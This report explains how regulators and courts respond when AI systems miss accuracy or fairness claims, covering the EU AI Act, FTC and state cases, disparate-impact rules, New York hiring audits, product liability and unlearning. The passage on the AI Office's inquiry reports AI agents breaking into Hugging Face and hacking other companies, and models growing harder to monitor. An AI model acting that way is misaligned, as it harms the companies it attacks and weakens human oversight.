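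Upstart's monitor had a broader task than Guidehouse did, because it could look for a better model instead of checking a calculation. But it had no figure for the acceptable loss and no power to impose one. If the parties had agreed on that figure, τ, before the search, the monitor could have determined whether a candidate qualified. Either side might then have refused to sign, because neither would have known what the limit would require it to give up.

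Of the three, only Amsterdam kept its existing method, which is what a Seldonian procedure does when a model fails its safety test. This was easier for a city than it would be for a company, because staff were already reviewing applications and no revenue depended on the model. The city would have to measure wrongful investigations by its staff in the same way to know whether they treat migrants, women and Dutch nationals more equally than the model did.

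## Who answers when a stated threshold is missed

Suppose the supplier of the hiring screen states that it judges 80 percent of applicants correctly, but an employer measures only 72 percent. If the employer tested 200 applicants, the gap is unlikely to be chance, because a screen with 80 percent accuracy would score that low less than one time in 100. With 50 applicants, it would score that low about one time in nine. If the shortfall is real, the supplier's liability depends on which law applies and who has to prove what.

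| Legal route | Who acts | What they have to show | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | National authorities | The system or its documents breach the Act | Correction, withdrawal, fine |
| AI Act, general-purpose models | European Commission | The provider breached its duties | Restriction, recall, fine |
| US consumer protection law | Federal Trade Commission, state attorneys general | The company's claim was false, misleading or unsupported | Limits on future claims |
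| US discrimination law | Mainly states and private plaintiffs | A practice caused an unjustified disparity | Payment, duty to test |
| EU product liability law | The injured person | A defect caused the damage | Compensation |

### Correction, withdrawal and fines under the AI Act

Under Article 20 of the AI Act, a provider that has reason to believe its high-risk system breaches the Act must correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, and inform the organisations that use it. The provider must also demonstrate compliance if an authority asks. If an authority finds that a risky system breaches the Act, Article 79 lets it set a deadline of at most 15 working days for corrective action. After the deadline, the authority can restrict the system or remove it from the market.

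Missing a declared figure doesn't automatically breach the accuracy duty, which requires "appropriate" accuracy. If a supplier declares 80 percent accuracy for a hiring screen that achieves 72 percent, and 72 percent is appropriate, correcting the figure in the instructions could be enough. To force the supplier to improve the model, the authority would have to show that 72 percent is too low. The authority could also challenge a screen that meets its declared figure if that figure is itself too low, such as 60 percent.

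Article 99 caps fines for breaching a provider's duties at €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the cap is the lower of the two. A company with a turnover of €2 billion therefore risks up to €60 million, and a start-up with a turnover of €5 million risks up to €150,000. The maximum fine for giving authorities incorrect or misleading information is €7.5 million or 1 percent of turnover. The penalties chapter has applied since August 2025, according to the European Parliament's timeline, but authorities cannot yet fine a provider for an inaccurate hiring screen because the accuracy duty starts in December 2027.

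If the supplier followed a harmonised standard that covered accuracy, the screen would be presumed to comply, and the authority would have to rebut that presumption. No such standard was available by October 2026. Even if a system complies, Article 82 lets an authority demand action when it still poses a risk.

Under Article 25, an employer also becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. A modification is substantial if the original provider did not plan for it in its conformity assessment and it affects compliance or changes the intended purpose. Choosing a cut-off within the range that the supplier tested would probably not count. Retraining the screen on the employer's own staff records probably would, and the employer would then be responsible for the new model's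 accuracy. The original supplier would still have to cooperate, for example by providing technical information. The only exception is for a supplier whose system was not originally high-risk and who clearly specified that it must not be changed into a high-risk one. This doesn't cover the supplier of a hiring screen, which is high-risk from the start.

### What the AI Office has done since August 2026

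The European Commission itself enforces the Act for general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine providers up to 3 percent of turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff just before those powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

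The AI Office, the responsible Commission department, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55. The office also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on other providers' models.

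The AI Office's most prominent inquiry began with incidents rather than a missed threshold. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that a Commission spokesman said on 11 September that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. By October the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their agents had hacked other companies, according to *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026), and lawyers disagreed about how far the AI Act reaches.

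*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked both companies for more details. The Commission wanted to know how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

Article 55 sets no limit that the Commission could accuse the companies of exceeding, so the Commission would have to argue that their safeguards were inadequate or that a company had broken a commitment in its own safety framework. The second argument is simpler, but the evidence for it comes mostly from the company. An open letter to EU leaders, summarised by Uuk, warns that the most demanding duties rest on providers' self-declarations and calls for the capacity to verify claims about computing power and evaluation results. The letter also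 urges the Commission to follow its questions with evaluations, market removal and fines, which suggests that the Commission had not yet used those measures.

### When the company's own number becomes the standard

Under US consumer protection law, a company that advertises a level of accuracy must have evidence for it, even if no law requires that level. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) therefore doesn't have to decide how accurate a product should be.

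Workado sold software for detecting AI-written text and advertised it as 98 percent accurate. Independent testing found it 53 percent accurate on general-purpose content, according to the FTC's April 2025 announcement. The FTC alleged that Workado had trained or fine-tuned the model to classify only academic writing, although the company advertised that the training included blog posts and Wikipedia entries. The detector might have been much more accurate on student essays, so an honest claim would have needed to specify the kind of text as well as the percentage.

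Under the FTC's final order, Workado may make claims about effectiveness only if they are not misleading and it has competent and reliable evidence when it makes them. It must keep that evidence, notify customers, and report on its compliance after one year and in each of the next three. Each violation can cost the company up to $53,088. The order doesn't require Workado to improve the detector, so it could still sell one that is right 53 percent of the time, as long as it didn't claim higher accuracy.

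IntelliVision, which makes facial recognition software, claimed its software had "zero gender or racial bias". In December 2024 the FTC alleged that the company had no evidence for this, and that it had trained the software on images of about 100,000 people, not the millions it advertised. Biometric Update's *IntelliVision censured for misleading biometric accuracy and bias claims by FTC* reports that tests by the US standards agency NIST had found match rates that varied between demographic groups.

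No finite test could support a claim of exactly zero difference in error rates between groups. If the software wrongly rejected 1 percent of 10,000 genuine matches in each of two groups, the margin of error on the difference would be about 0.3 percentage points. IntelliVision could instead claim that its error rates differed by less than half a percentage point on a named test. The FTC later finalised the order, which requires competent and reliable testing to support any future claim about accuracy or lack of bias.

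Texas applied the same principle to Pieces Technologies, whose software drafts clinical notes for hospitals. The company advertised a "critical hallucination rate" and a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 0.001 percent, or one in 100,000, according to Privacy World's *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm Over False Claims* (2024). The state called the figures "likely inaccurate".

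The rate is hard to interpret without knowing what it counts. Pieces said it had generated more than 5.4 million summaries, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. One severe error per 100,000 summaries would mean about 54 faulty summaries. If the rate counted individual statements and each summary contained 20, it would mean about 1,080 errors. To show with 95 percent confidence that fewer than one summary in 100,000 had a severe error, reviewers would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors.

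The September 2024 settlement addressed this ambiguity by requiring Pieces to clearly explain its metrics or have an outside auditor substantiate them, according to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*. Texas law allows penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, but Pieces said the agreement was not a financial settlement, Healthcare Dive reported. The company denied wrongdoing and told the HIPAA Journal that its rate was accurate. The case shows how a state can challenge a number, but it doesn't establish the true error rate because no court tested the figure.

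DiResta (2026) reports in *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* that the FTC has continued to pursue false performance claims even as it has retreated from other AI cases. In December 2025 it set aside an order against Rytr, a writing tool that could produce fake reviews, because the possibility of misuse did not make the tool unlawful. It sought much larger sums from companies that had promised customers an income. For example, a proposed order against Air AI includes an $18 million judgment over claims about earnings, refunds and product performance.

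### Earnest and the duty to retrain

Discrimination law can make a company answer for a model's results even if the company never advertised a number. In July 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025). Earnest denied the allegations.

In its *Assurance of Discontinuance*, the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office alleged that, until 2017, Earnest's refinancing model scored applicants partly on the average loan default rate at their college. Two people with the same income and debts could therefore receive different scores if their colleges had different default rates. The office alleged that this made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely to be penalised than white ones. It also alleged that Earnest had designed a later model to replicate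 decisions from its refinancing business, including arbitrary ones, which an accurate model would have reproduced.

The state treated the failure to test for disparate impact as part of the violation. Its allegations don't give the size of the gap in approvals or compare it with a threshold. This approach made the case easier to bring, but gave other lenders no figure to aim for.

The settlement constrains training more directly than the consumer protection orders do. Earnest must "test, monitor, train, retrain, or otherwise modify" its lending models to comply with discrimination and consumer law. It must test them every year and after events such as a model update or a credible complaint from an employee. It must also keep records of each model's training algorithm, data, parameters and test results. An investigator could use these records to reconstruct how a model changed after a bad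 result. But the testing clause sets no maximum disparity, so Earnest and the state could still disagree about whether a model needs retraining.

The state also challenged the reasons Earnest gave rejected applicants. Employees chose these reasons from a menu that at times omitted educational factors, even though the models used them. If the right reason was missing, they picked another. A fairness test on approvals would not reveal this, because a lender can treat groups equally in approvals and still give rejected applicants the wrong reasons.

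### The federal retreat from disparate impact

Federal agencies have moved in the opposite direction since April 2025, when President Trump ordered them to avoid using disparate impact as far as possible. Husch Blackwell's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact and "Unfair Discrimination" Enforcement* (2026) and *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) describe the main steps.

| Date | Federal body | Step |
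|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Justice Department | Removed disparate impact from its rules for programmes that receive federal money |
| January 2026 | Housing department (HUD) | Proposed removing its disparate impact rules for housing; still pending in August |
| 9 June 2026 | Justice Department | Concluded that the employment guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of the law |
| 30 June 2026 | Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) | Withdrew two guidance documents almost 40 years old |
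| 21 July 2026 | Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) | Ended the "effects test" in its lending rules |
| 7 August 2026 | FTC | Stopped bringing disparate impact claims |

The opinion from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel leaves the employment statute in force. It binds only the EEOC and is not a court ruling, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*. If courts adopted its reasoning, however, plaintiffs would find it much harder to win. They would have to prove that the practice itself caused the disparity, and that an available alternative would be equally effective and cause less disparity.

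In the search for a fairer credit model described earlier, "equally effective" corresponds to τ = 0, or no loss of predictive performance. A candidate that halved a ten-point gap but raised the error rate from 10.0 to 10.2 percent would not qualify, unless the plaintiff could show that the difference didn't matter to the business.

The *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and “Unfair Discrimination” Claims* argues that almost every practice affects some groups differently, that a company can reliably avoid liability only by balancing its results by race, and that the business-necessity defence often gives little protection in practice. It also criticises the four-fifths rule and BISG, a method that estimates race from names and addresses.

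BISG mislabels many Black people, as the North Carolina study found. These errors usually shrink the measured gap, so they are more likely to hide a disparity than to create a false one.

The FTC will still pursue intentional discrimination, and it argues that investigators can uncover a bad motive behind a neutral policy. This approach may work if a lender deliberately chose a proxy for race. It is less useful if the model picked up the proxy during ordinary training, because the supplier may have wanted only to reduce prediction errors and still released a screening tool with a selection-rate ratio of 0.6.

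States and private plaintiffs can still bring disparate impact claims under laws that the federal changes don't reach, but the Earnest settlement would be harder to repeat in the same form. Massachusetts based its claim about college default rates on federal lending law and treated the federal violation as a violation of state law. Now that the CFPB has changed its rules, a similar case would probably have to rely more on the state's own law.

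A second FTC proposal could affect training directly. The FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) warns that steering a model's outputs away from what users expect may deceive them, even if the company does so to comply with a state law such as Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act. According to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Ideological Manipulation* (2026), the FTC also argues that federal law overrides such a state law where the two conflict.

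A developer that gave up two points of accuracy to close a gap between groups might therefore have to disclose this clearly to users. Under the proposal, a truthful disclosure may prevent deception. The proposal also distinguishes ordinary mistakes from deliberate steering, but Spencer Fane (2026) notes that a company could still be liable for overstating how rarely its system errs. The comment period closed on 31 July, and DiResta still described the statement as a proposal on 19 August.

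### New York's audits without a pass mark

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to publish the results of a yearly independent audit. The auditor calculates selection-rate ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity, including combinations of the two. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.5 complies. An employer that doesn't publish a required audit can be fined up to $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones.

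Few employers have published audit reports. Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, checked 391 employers and found 18 reports. They could not tell how many of the others broke the law. The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human decisions, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs does. In December 2025 the state comptroller reported that the city's enforcement agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

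An employer with a poor ratio has a reason not to publish it. The fine for not publishing is small, while a published ratio of 0.5 could help a rejected applicant bring a discrimination claim under another law. Because the city sets no minimum ratio, even an employer with a ratio of 0.85 can't show that it met a city standard.

### Compensation for people whom a product injures

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person normally has to prove that the product was defective, that damage occurred, and that the defect caused it. If the product breached a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage, the court presumes it was defective, and the manufacturer has to rebut that presumption.

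A company's own accuracy claim is not a mandatory safety requirement, so missing it doesn't trigger this presumption. The claim can still help the injured person, because courts consider how the manufacturer presented the product when they decide what safety people were entitled to expect.

Causation can be difficult to prove even when a binding threshold exists. Suppose the law required a melanoma app to find 90 percent of cancers and it found only 80 percent. Out of 100 patients with melanoma, the app would miss 20, while one that just met the threshold would miss ten. If the compliant app found every cancer that the actual app found, the shortfall would account for half of the missed cases, but no individual patient could tell which half they were in. The Directive helps patients by presuming causation when the damage is typical of the defect, though the manufacturer can again contest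 the presumption.

The Directive covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data. Discrimination alone does not qualify, so an applicant wrongly rejected by a hiring screen would have to rely on another law.

### Changing or deleting the model

A fine does not change the model. If the problem comes from particular training data, such as ratings by a prejudiced supervisor, the developer can remove those records and retrain from scratch, but this is expensive for a large model. Machine unlearning is meant to remove the records' influence from the existing model at lower cost.

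Marino, Kurmanji and Lane (2025), in *Bridge the Gaps between Machine Unlearning and AI Regulation*, define success by comparison with retraining. Unlearning and retraining both involve chance, so each can produce a range of models. For any property B that the finished model might have, unlearning must satisfy

P(B after unlearning) ≤ e^ε × P(B after retraining) + δ

and the same must hold with the two probabilities exchanged. Here ε and δ measure how far the results may differ. If both are zero, unlearning is exact.

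Let B mean that the hiring screen's selection-rate ratio is below 0.8. If retraining without the prejudiced ratings would produce such a screen 20 percent of the time, and ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, unlearning would do so at most

1.105 × 0.20 + 0.01 = 0.231

or about 23 percent of the time. But if retraining would fail 90 percent of the time, good unlearning would fail almost as often. The definition guarantees similarity to a retrained model, and the developer still has to test whether the result meets the threshold.

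When unlearning is meant to improve a model's accuracy, Marino and colleagues suggest judging it mainly by that accuracy. The developer may not need to find every mislabelled record if removing some raises accuracy enough. However, the studies they review reach different conclusions about whether partial removal helps or can backfire. Unlearning can also reduce accuracy elsewhere or expose information about the remaining data. In their reading, unlearning can't cure a breach of the AI Act's data rules, because those rules apply to the data set itself.

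Regulators have also ordered companies to delete models. In 2021 the FTC required Everalbum, a photo storage company, to delete facial recognition models it had developed with users' photographs after misleading them about its practices. The FTC's 2023 settlement with the pharmacy chain Rite Aid required the company to delete images and models built from them, and banned it from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years. Both orders responded to how the companies had collected data or used the technology, not to a missed accuracy threshold. Deletion would be a severe response to a model that scored 78 percent instead of the stated 80, since retraining the model or correcting the claim might solve the problem.

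### Do penalties encourage modest or vague numbers?

A company that must pay when it misses its own stated threshold can protect itself by stating a lower one. Some of this caution is useful. If a screen scores 80 percent on 1,000 test cases and the supplier advertises 80, an equally large second test has about a 50 percent chance of scoring below that figure. If the supplier advertises 77, the chance drops to about 5 percent, so buyers can rely more on the lower figure.

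A supplier could protect itself further by advertising 60 percent, but this would give buyers little information, and competition may discourage such low claims. A supplier could also keep its advertised number high by choosing an easier test or a more favorable metric, so Pieces's duty to define its metrics matters more than the label "severe hallucination rate".

A vague claim such as "highly accurate" is harder to police than "98 percent accurate" because it has no definite meaning to test. Companies can't always avoid a challenge by leaving out the percentage, since the FTC also challenged IntelliVision's claim that its software had one of the highest accuracy rates on the market. But none of the orders against Workado, IntelliVision and Pieces requires the company to advertise a number. The cases also don't show whether competitors later made more careful claims or removed their figures.

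The small number of audits published in New York is the closest evidence that companies prefer to say nothing, though some employers may not have used a tool that the law covers. The AI Act will make silence harder for suppliers of high-risk systems by requiring them to declare accuracy, but they can still declare a low figure.
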